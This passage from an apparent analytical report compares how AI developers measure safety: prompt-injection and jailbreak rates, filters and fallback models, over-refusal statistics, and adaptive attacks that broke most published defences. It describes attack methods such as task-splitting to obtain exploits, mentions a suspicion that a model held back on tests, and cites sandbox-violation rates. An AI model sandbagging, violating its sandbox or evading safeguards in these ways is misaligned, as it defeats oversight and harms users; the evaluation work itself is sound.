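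Developers sometimes sell a model at a different setting from the one they tested for safety. GPT-5 Pro is GPT-5's reasoning model with extra parallel computation. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for Pro because it considered the ordinary version's results a strong proxy. This is plausible for refusals, since more reasoning made only a small difference to robustness in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. It is less convincing for dangerous capabilities, which extra computation could well increase. In either case, a reader who compares Pro's benchmark scores with the published refusal rates is looking at results from two different configurations.

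### Two prompt-injection rates for one model

Astra's system card contains two tests of prompt injection. OpenAI ran one internally, and the other came from Gray Swan.

| Setting | Internal test | Gray Swan test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Generated by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | 1,810 selected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests |
| Figure | Share of attempts resisted | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
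| Better result | Higher | Lower |
| Previous model | 96.23% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | 8.5% |

The internal result amounts to an attack success rate of 0.21%, about a fortieth of the 8.5% in the other column. Much of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and every scenario is equally hard, a single attempt in the Gray Swan test would succeed with probability

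$$1-(1-0.085)^{1/15}\approx 0.6\%.$$

If some scenarios are easier than others, the average for a single attempt must be higher than this. The remaining difference, a factor of about three or more, must come from something else, such as the attacks themselves. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type, so the internal attacks may be more similar to those it was trained on. The Gray Swan test also included safeguards, which should have lowered its rate.

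The two tests also show different amounts of improvement over Astra's predecessor. Successful attacks became about eighteen times rarer in the internal test, while the 15-attempt attack success rate in Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of about three. Both results support the claim that Astra is more robust, but a buyer who saw only one of them would judge the size of the improvement very differently depending on which it was.

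Anthropic's September card calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on "the external Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark", and OpenAI calls Gray Swan's test the "IPI benchmark". Even if both names refer to the same series, its attacks come from successive contests, so a reader has to check that both companies used the same selection of attacks and the same number of attempts.

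OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives "attack success rate" yet another meaning. There it is how often attackers recovered the model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The second figure is almost identical to the 0.21% from the internal prompt-injection test, but it doesn't measure whether the model obeys a malicious email.

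### One virology test in three reports

The best-documented comparison of settings covers SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a dangerous-capability test in which models must find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all included a version of it in reports they published in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares what the three companies disclosed.

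| | OpenAI, o3 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Choose one answer | Choose one answer | Choose all correct answers |
| Confidence interval | No | Yes | No |
| Human experts' score | Yes | No | Yes |

The answer format has a large effect on scores. On a question with five options, a model that guesses at random is right 20% of the time if only one option is correct. If it has to find the exact set of correct answers, there are 31 possible sets, so a guess is right about 3% of the time.

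OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 in the easier format, which suggested that o3 was no better at this kind of work. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format that it recommends, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling, so that it could no longer separate the two models. For a company deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one, this is a serious difference. (OpenAI could hardly have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report.)

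The same figures show why scores in the three reports aren't directly comparable. o3 scores 15 points lower in the harder format than in the easier one, a bigger gap than the 9 points between o3 and o1 in the harder format. Comparing Gemini's score in the easier format with Claude's in the harder one would therefore tend to overestimate Gemini's ability relative to Claude's. The early question set that OpenAI and Google used also differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not account for all 15 points.

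### What the STREAM check found

Reed and colleagues used the virology test as one case in a broader check against STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and others proposed for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, the results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, since a test graded by people needs different details from one graded by a model, and Reed and colleagues count 23 in their overall totals.

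For most tests, two analysts separately judged each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three researchers then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one report or another, but no single report came close to that number for any test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These counts measure how much a company disclosed, not how well it ran the tests or how safe its model was.

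All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. None gave an example question from a benchmark, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have shown the company's conclusion wrong. The lack of a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities matters most for comparing vendors, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. If one company gives its model tools and many attempts while another asks each question once, the second company's model will look less dangerous.

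Missing baselines also affect how alarming a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not what level it had reached. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Reed and colleagues note that the comparison favours Gemini on the virology test, where the experts answered in a harder format than Gemini did.

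Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so outside readers can't tell whether a good score requires recalling facts or planning a sequence of steps. With only 33 questions, the test is also imprecise. Each question is worth about three percentage points, and a score near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 points either way.

The check is limited evidence about today's reports. The three reports appeared before STREAM did, so their developers could not have followed it, and all three companies have since published many more. Reed and colleagues also deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports of the time. STREAM did not cover *red teaming* (attempts by testers to break a model's defences), so the study did not assess how well companies document their jailbreak tests.

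### Reasons for leaving details out

Companies withhold test questions mainly because a question about weapons may contain sensitive information, and because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Publishing a working jailbreak prompt would also let anyone who reads it use it.

These reasons justify keeping most questions secret, but they don't explain why reports leave out error bars, the number of runs or the answer format. Reed and colleagues argue that readers could learn a lot from a single example, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, without spoiling the test. Under STREAM, a company can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if an outside party confirms them. Some developers already share more with government AI institutes than with the public. That may improve scrutiny of each model, but it doesn't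 help a buyer who has only the published reports.

Reed and colleagues also mention that companies sometimes test models under severe time pressure before a release. But many of the missing details would take little time to add. For instance, the number of questions and the standard answer format are usually in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

### Capability scores have settings too

Capability figures depend on how the developer ran the model, even though they look more standardised than safety figures because several vendors use benchmarks with the same names. OpenAI therefore plots performance in the GPT-5.6 card as a curve across levels of reasoning effort. More effort doesn't always improve results. In its card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic first reported that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at the "max" setting, then corrected this to "high".

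Asking each question several times can change a score even more. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of three kinds of question, which a model answers correctly 90%, 60% and 5% of the time. The developer could ask each question once, ask it 32 times and submit the most common answer, or ask it 32 times and count it as solved if any answer is right. The scores in the table hold if the answers are independent, all wrong answers to a question are the same, and a coin toss decides ties.

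| Chance that one answer is right | One answer | Majority of 32 | Any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 87% | 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 81% |
| Whole benchmark | 52% | 62% | 94% |

The model is the same in every column. A majority vote helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. The last column is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer, such as automated tests for a computer program.

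In a well-known case, Google compared MMLU scores obtained by different methods when it released its first Gemini report in December 2023. Its headline comparison was 90.0% for Gemini Ultra against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini Ultra's score came from a method that sampled 32 chains of reasoning and took the majority answer when enough of them agreed. GPT-4's came from the standard method, with five worked examples in the prompt and one answer. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% by the standard method, below GPT-4. When Google applied the 32-sample method to both models, Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3%. The report included all four scores.

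The tools a model can use also affect its score. Anthropic's September card lists Humanity's Last Exam among its tests of agentic search, and an appendix gives the blocklist for it. Such lists normally keep a model away from pages that contain the answers. A score from a model that can search the web isn't comparable with one from a model that works from memory, and two search scores may differ because their blocklists do.

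Scoring rules can also reverse an order. HealthBench, a test of medical advice, tends to reward long answers because they have more chances to include something that earns points. OpenAI adjusts for this with a penalty on every character beyond 2,000 and a bonus for shorter answers:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{raw score}-2.99\times\frac{\text{average length}-2000}{500}.$$

GPT-5.5 has a raw score of 58.4 with answers that average 2,313 characters, and Astra has a raw score of 56.9 with answers that average 1,760. After the adjustment for length, GPT-5.5 falls to 56.5 and Astra rises to 58.3. The adjustment is reasonable, but a rival's raw score should be compared with OpenAI's raw score, which the card prints in brackets.

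Testers can disagree about a model's capabilities even within one report. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, describes the biology results in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Some of OpenAI's tests showed a slight decline from GPT-6 Astra, while the outside group Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of both. thezvi suspects the model noticed some of the tests and held back. Differences between the tests could also explain the results.

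### Comparisons with a developer's own earlier models

Many safety tables in developers' reports include only the company's own models. OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic compares Mythos 5.2 with other Claude models. This avoids many of the problems above, because one developer can test all the models with the same prompts, judge and settings. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, the violation rates were 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. With more than 1,800 scenarios, the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2 is too large for that.

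Such comparisons also help a company catch declines in safety. thezvi reports that OpenAI noticed a drop in jailbreak resistance in its GPT-6.2 models and partly made up for it by adjusting what the models refuse.

However, a test built from an old model's failures exaggerates the new model's improvement. Suppose each model fails on 10% of all attacks, and their failures are independent. If the developer keeps only the attacks that succeeded against the old model, the old model resists none of them and the new one resists 90%, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI's static jailbreak test has a milder form of this bias, because the attacker models were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the older models' scores. It took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. This guards against the possibility that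 Astra might merely have learned to recognise one attacker's style, but it doesn't correct the bias. The multi-turn test adapts to each model, so it measures the improvement more fairly.

A comparison may also change two things at once. In the hidden-reasoning test, the drop from 54.0% to 0.2% is between GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The result shows that the whole product became much harder to attack in this way, but not how much of the change is due to the model rather than the safeguards.

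Even within one vendor's reports, an older model's scores can't always be compared with a newer model's. OpenAI's tables use the latest versions of its earlier models, whose results may differ from those at launch. The company also revises its prompts, graders and policies, and warns that scores from older system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. For example, it merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests in the GPT-5.6 card, and dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

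Readers can't rank vendors by their rates of improvement. OpenAI's eighteenfold gain on prompt injection and Anthropic's almost sevenfold gain on sandbox violations are for different behaviours. The two companies also started from different levels, and the one with the weaker earlier model had more room to improve.

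## Which safeguards, and whose rules, does each report test?

A developer can test the same model twice on the same prompts and get very different failure rates, depending on which safeguards it leaves on. The developer also decides what counts as a failure, because its judges apply its own usage policy. Readers can easily miss both choices because the model's name in the table stays the same.

### Four things a report may have tested

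Developers use several layers of safeguards, including refusal training, filters (separate programs that can block a model's inputs or outputs) and, in their own apps, a system prompt with safety instructions. Testers can include some or all of these layers, and what readers can learn from the result depends on which ones the test included.

| What the testers ran | What a reader can learn | Example from Anthropic's September card |
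|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | What somebody could do with the model if its refusals failed completely | Influence campaigns run by a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 |
| Trained model alone | How the model itself responds to harmful requests | 94.67% of responses harmless |
| Model behind filters | Whether an attacker can get harmful help through the service | No universal jailbreak in about 74 hours of attacks |
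| Consumer product | What users of the company's own app get | 99.53% of responses harmless |

Anthropic sent the same harmful prompts, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, first to the model alone and then to the model with the system prompt of its app, claude.ai. With the system prompt, the share of harmful responses fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The system prompt also changed how Anthropic's models ranked against each other on this test.

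| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses more often than the other three models. With it, Fable 5.1 practically tied with Fable 5 for the best result, and Opus 5 had the worst. The 99.53% figure doesn't apply to products that other companies build on Fable 5.1 with their own instructions.

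Even the claude.ai column doesn't describe the complete product, because Anthropic left its production filters off in these tests. With filters on, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the model gives it and the filter misses it:

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{model complies})\times P(\text{filter misses}\mid\text{model complies}).$$

Suppose vendor A's model complies with 5% of harmful requests and its filter catches 95% of those answers, while vendor B's model complies with 1% and has no filter. If both vendors test the model alone, A looks five times worse. In use, A's system answers 0.25% of harmful requests and B's answers 1%.

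A model's name doesn't reliably show whether a test included its filters. Anthropic's September card uses "Fable 5.1" for the model with its filters in the cyber chapter, and for the model without them in the chapter on harmful requests.

### One model sold as two products

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with two different sets of safeguards, so they show most clearly why it matters which safeguards a report tests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security reports that when Fable's filters block a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

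Anthropic explained how the cyber filter works when it released the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model. The filter then blocks or allows the traffic based on both results. It activated so consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic didn't report separate scores for Fable 5.1.

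Mythos 5.1, tested with safeguards off, produced a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) in 245 of 250 attempts on flaws in an old version of Firefox. Opus 5 did so 131 times. A customer who took those results to describe Fable 5.1 would badly overestimate what the public can do with it.

The two products use the same model, so scores in mathematics or law can't tell them apart. A filter can make their scores differ, but the difference may be misleading. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The cyber filter had fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A buyer who saw only the two scores might have concluded that Fable, the product with the stronger safeguards, had a weaker model.

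In July, according to paddo, many users thought Anthropic had made Fable 5 less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking company showed that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic first planned an even less visible safeguard for Fable 5. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company intended to quietly lower the quality of answers to people who seemed to be developing rival language models. Critics objected that this would stop academic researchers from benchmarking the model, and Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8. Under the original plan, an outside tester could have mistaken the safeguard's effect on the answers for a limit of the model's ability.

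Passing blocked requests to an older fallback model also makes the product only as secure as that model. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A test of Fable's underlying model alone would have missed all of them.

### Results before and after safeguards

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit FAR.AI argued for publishing test results from before and after safeguards are applied, which they call *pre-mitigation* and *post-mitigation* evaluations. Pre-mitigation results indicate how much harm would follow if someone got around the safeguards, stole the model or retrained it, while post-mitigation results indicate how well the safeguards work. A model may look safe only because it doesn't yet know enough to be dangerous, in which case its safeguards may be inadequate for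 a more capable successor.

In early 2025, few companies reported test results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI did so for its reasoning model o1. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but published no results with safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, and Alibaba gave basic results of the same kind for Qwen 2.5. Meta gave one vague sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

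To show what readers were missing, the researchers tested four models on the chemistry questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and measured how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
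| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

By compliance rate alone, o1 would be in the same group as Claude and Gemini, but the knowledge scores suggest that a failure of its safeguards would matter more than a failure of theirs. We also couldn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which complied with half of the requests, if we had only the knowledge scores.

Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge by asking the released versions questions they considered too mild to trigger a refusal. This method no longer works well, because newer models may refuse many such questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the tests by Desai and colleagues. That weakness supports the experiment's argument, because outsiders can't work out what such a model knows from its public version, and only the developer, or somebody with special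 access, can provide its score from before the safeguards were added. Bowen and colleagues proposed that companies unwilling to publish raw scores should at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to test models without safeguards.

Anthropic's September card and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra now both include results with and without safeguards. But the results with safeguards often come from different tests than the results without them, so a reader can't subtract one from the other to measure the safeguards' effect. The claude.ai comparison is an exception because it uses the same prompts, but it measures only the effect of the system prompt. Anthropic says its production filters helped make up for some of the model's weaknesses in long conversations, but its results for those conversations don't include the filters.

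### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

Failure rates on fixed prompts show little about how well safeguards withstand determined attackers, so the UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak must get the model to provide forbidden information with roughly the same accuracy as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

In its main comparison, the UK AI Security Institute tried to get two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, to help with biological misuse. Getting past the safeguards took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one. The institute links the progress to extra layers of protection, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. It has still found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

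The time needed to jailbreak a model varies as much within one period as between releases. Davies found a thirtyfold gap within a single model between biological misuse and other harms. Companies also differed, with some providers' latest models taking his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms both patterns without giving those numbers, and adds that basic jailbreaks anyone could find worked on some recent systems. It doesn't name the companies, so buyers can't use it to choose a vendor.

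Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and a little probability shows how rough. Suppose each time comes from one search and a successful attack is equally likely to turn up at any moment. For two equally secure systems with search times *X* and *Y*,

$$\Pr(X\ge kY)=\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

Luck alone would make the later system take at least 42 times as long as the earlier one (7 hours against 10 minutes) in about 2% of such comparisons, so it is an unlikely explanation for that gap. Luck would produce a tenfold gap like the one between providers, in one direction or the other, 18% of the time. The experts' account of their attacks is stronger evidence than the times. They broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system.

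So the 10 minutes don't include the work of discovering the public attack. If someone publishes the attack on the second system, the time needed to break that system could also drop to minutes, unless the developer fixes the weakness.

A result from September 2026 suggests that some safeguards have become much harder to break. Anthropic reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, with more than 6,500 requests, and found no universal jailbreak. Under the same simple model of luck, if finding one took under 25 hours on average, the chance of 74 hours without a success would be less than 5%. The 25 hours isn't directly comparable with the institute's seven hours, because the testers were different people, worked on hacking rather than biology, and were trying to complete particular tasks as well as find a universal jailbreak.

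### Whose rules decide what counts as a failure

A model's result on a safety test can depend heavily on its developer's rules. For example, people look for security flaws in software both to repair them and to break in. Each developer decides whether its model may help with this search, so an answer that passes under one developer's rules can fail under another's.

Anthropic loosened its own rules within a few months, between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Any user of Fable 5.1 may ask it to find flaws in *source code*, the readable text of a program. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form, because attackers usually have no access to the source code. A model that points out a flaw in source code would therefore break the rules for Fable 5 but not those for Fable 5.1.

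The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker in 24 scenarios, each with a file of flawed code. Anthropic reports that the attacker got the model to identify the flaws, and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but never obtained a working exploit. None of this counts as a break under the new policy, but a judge who applied the older policy to the same transcripts would have reported many breaks.

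Two vendors' results could also differ only because their rules do, even if their models behave identically. Suppose a test has 100 requests, 40 of which ask the model to find flaws in source code, and both vendors' models answer those 40 and refuse the other 60. The vendor that forbids such help reports a failure rate of 40%, and the vendor that allows it reports zero. If both models refuse all 100, the strict vendor reports no errors, while the permissive one reports 40 over-refusals.

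Whether an answer counts as a failure can also depend on who the customer is. Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. But organisations that Anthropic has vetted can apply to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity work, so they may be meant to receive answers that would be failures if given to a member of the public.

Rules also have to specify whether a judge considers a single answer or everything the user is trying to do. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one had only identified and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the work into individually harmless requests and never told Fable 5.1 the overall aim. Four of these produced a working exploit, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic fairly concludes that Fable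 5.1 alone produced no complete exploit, though someone judging by the outcome could reasonably say that the attackers succeeded in four cases. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 also has monitoring for patterns of misuse across several requests. A test of single answers wouldn't measure the effect of that monitoring.

Much of Fable 5.1's lower score on harmful requests comes from disagreement over how to answer questions about drugs. In one test, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict judge treated such procedural detail as harmful, even though many of the responses discouraged drug use. A company that accepted harm-reduction advice about drugs might pass the same answer. The 5.2 models scored lower again on some of these measures, and thezvi suspects that "Fable 5.2 is right and the rubric is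 wrong" in many cases.

### Refusing too much

To measure over-refusal, developers pair harmful prompts with harmless ones on similar subjects, as Anthropic did for the table of its models above. The claude.ai system prompt made Fable 5.1 much safer while raising its over-refusal only from zero to 0.34%. The tradeoff was less favourable for Claude Sonnet 5. Its card reports that it refused malicious cyber requests in Anthropic's coding product much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

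Over-refusal rates measured without filters can greatly understate how often users meet a block. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts in the test without a system prompt. When Anthropic launched it in June 2026, the company said that its filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. A journalist at Understanding AI set them off by asking "What is protein?" (The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.)

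Most people such a filter stops are probably harmless, because malicious users are rare. Suppose it triggers in 4% of sessions, and one session in 1,000 is malicious. Even if it catches every malicious session, 39 of every 40 triggers occur in harmless sessions.

Anthropic counts a false positive only when a filter blocks something it wasn't intended to block. Fable's filters deliberately cover most biology research, so blocking a cancer researcher's harmless question may count as correct. A company that forbids a whole subject can therefore report few false positives while turning away many legitimate users.

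Narrower rules may also explain some of the 55% drop in blocks from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and thezvi describes the new cybersecurity safeguards as similar to those of Opus 5.5.

Comparing vendors requires harmful and harmless prompts from the same tester. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless one. One pair consists of a request to retell a famous robbery with ways to defeat modern security systems, and a request for only the history. The researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, tested 26 models. The models are now old, but the results show how widely vendors' choices can differ. Lower is better in both columns, and the last row follows from the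 definitions.

| Model | Average risk score (0–100) | Over-refusal score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| A model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 |

Which model is best depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal, and on how common harmful requests are. If *R* is the risk score, *O* the over-refusal score, *h* the share of requests that are harmful and *K* the cost of a fully harmful answer relative to a needless refusal, the expected cost is proportional to

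$$hKR+(1-h)\,O.$$

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, DeepSeek-R1 is the best choice when *K* is below about 90, o1 when it is between 90 and 2,200, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it is between 2,200 and 5,500. Above 5,500, refusing everything is best. Gemini 2.5 Pro is never the best of the four. These thresholds are only illustrative, but they explain why one company might sensibly block nearly all biology research while answering almost anything about tax fraud. A successful biological attack could do vastly more harm than a needless refusal.

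The developer's name is a poor guide to these figures. Knight and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's next model after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor but had a much higher risk score.

### From counting refusals to judging harm

Early tests only searched answers for refusal phrases. This method passes a model that refuses but then gives related practical details, as Fable 5.1 did in the drug example, and fails one that steers the user to something safe without refusing.

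Newer tests measure how much an answer would help someone do harm. For each adversarial prompt, experts working with Knight and colleagues wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. Three language models answered the questions for each response, and the majority decided. An answer that appears to comply but gives fictional or useless instructions scores low. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models were also in the test, so a shared preference for their own style of answer could have influenced the scores. Specific questions reduce this risk compared with a general request to rate an answer's harmfulness.

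Anthropic has also moved away from counting refusals. Its main measure is the share of responses that don't facilitate the requested harm, whether or not the model refuses. Its new test of influence campaigns has 16 scenarios, with 10 conversations for each. Anthropic counts partial help towards a harmful goal as harmful in this test, even if the model stops before the end. Counting partial help this way can raise a model's failure rate even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

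Scoring models on harm instead of refusal makes the score more relevant to public safety, but it also favours models that are too weak to do harm. Readers need results from before safeguards were added, which Bowen and colleagues asked companies to publish, to distinguish these weak models from knowledgeable ones with good safeguards.

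## Do good results on fixed tests hold up in use?

Many published safety figures come from *fixed tests* (also called static tests), in which the developer chooses the prompts or scenarios beforehand and gives every model the same ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested an open-weight model on 60 single prompts and 40 short conversations in each category of harm, ran each one three times, and gave the same set to rival models. But real users and attackers may lead up to a request over several messages, or try something that nobody had thought of when the developer wrote the test.

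Newer models also resist a fixed set of attacks better as the set ages, even if models become no harder to break. Developers train new models to refuse the attacks they know about, and the prompts circulate online and end up in training data. Attackers drop the methods that have stopped working and look for others.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested whether defences that do well on fixed tests also withstand attacks adapted to them. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

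Most of the attacks were automated. A program proposed an attack, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. For each defence, the researchers picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work. They checked by hand that the successes were real and didn't just exploit a flaw in the scoring.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
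|---|---|---|
| Special instructions or markings in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that detect attacks | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 76% for one (95% if the attacker knew how it worked); the other failed every time |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest on a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that change the prompt, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the inventors had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%.

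The researchers think training on known attacks fails because the available collections are small and real attackers come up with different attacks. In their experience, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Developers also use such collections, and the researchers cite publications by xAI and Meta's Llama team as examples.

The 90% figures don't show how often attacks on a commercial product would work. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their automated attacks on filters could see the filter's confidence score, which a customer normally can't. They tested whether an attacker could break each defence at all, not how much work it would take. The UK AI Security Institute's attack times, which rose from minutes to hours between two systems, are a better measure of effort. Readers also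 can't use the rates to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attacks varied.

Automated attacks can also miss weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios, people succeeded in all of them and automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the contestants over a single program, because only one of them had to succeed in each scenario. It is also realistic, since one person who finds a working jailbreak can publish it. A good result against an automated attacker that adapts, such as the one OpenAI uses to test for multi-turn jailbreaks, is more reassuring than a good result on a fixed list, but it shows only that this attacker failed.

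### Leaked questions and leaked attacks

The presence of test items in training data, which researchers call *contamination*, also affects capability benchmarks. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said that, of the questions in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, the company trained only on the public training set. The training data had also included questions from the public test set. Anthropic says the scores it reported came from a separate, semi-private set that it hadn't trained on.

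A leaked question inflates a capability score by a limited amount. Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions, and a fifth of the benchmark has leaked. If the model remembers every leaked answer, its score is

$$0.8\times 80\%+0.2\times 100\%=84\%.$$

Leaked attack prompts can distort a safety score far more. Suppose new attacks succeed against a model 20% of the time, but the model has learned to refuse 90% of the prompts in a fixed set. The attack success rate on that set is

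$$0.1\times 20\%+0.9\times 0\%=2\%,$$

a tenth of the rate for new attacks. Attackers would still succeed 20% of the time or more, because they have no reason to keep using the prompts that fail.

This example assumes that the model learned nothing general from the leaked prompts. It would probably learn something, though the results for defences trained on known attacks suggest that this may not help much against a determined attacker. Training a model on published jailbreaks is legitimate, and it protects against people who copy attacks from the internet. But it is a mistake to then use the same attacks to estimate how well the model will withstand new ones.

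Keeping the questions secret solves most of the problem for a capability benchmark, because a score on hidden questions is a fair estimate of how well the model will do on similar ones. Keeping attack prompts secret stops the model from memorising them, but real attackers use whatever works rather than picking prompts at random from a similar set. In a dangerous-capability test, contamination makes a model look more hazardous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution.

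### Failures that develop over a conversation

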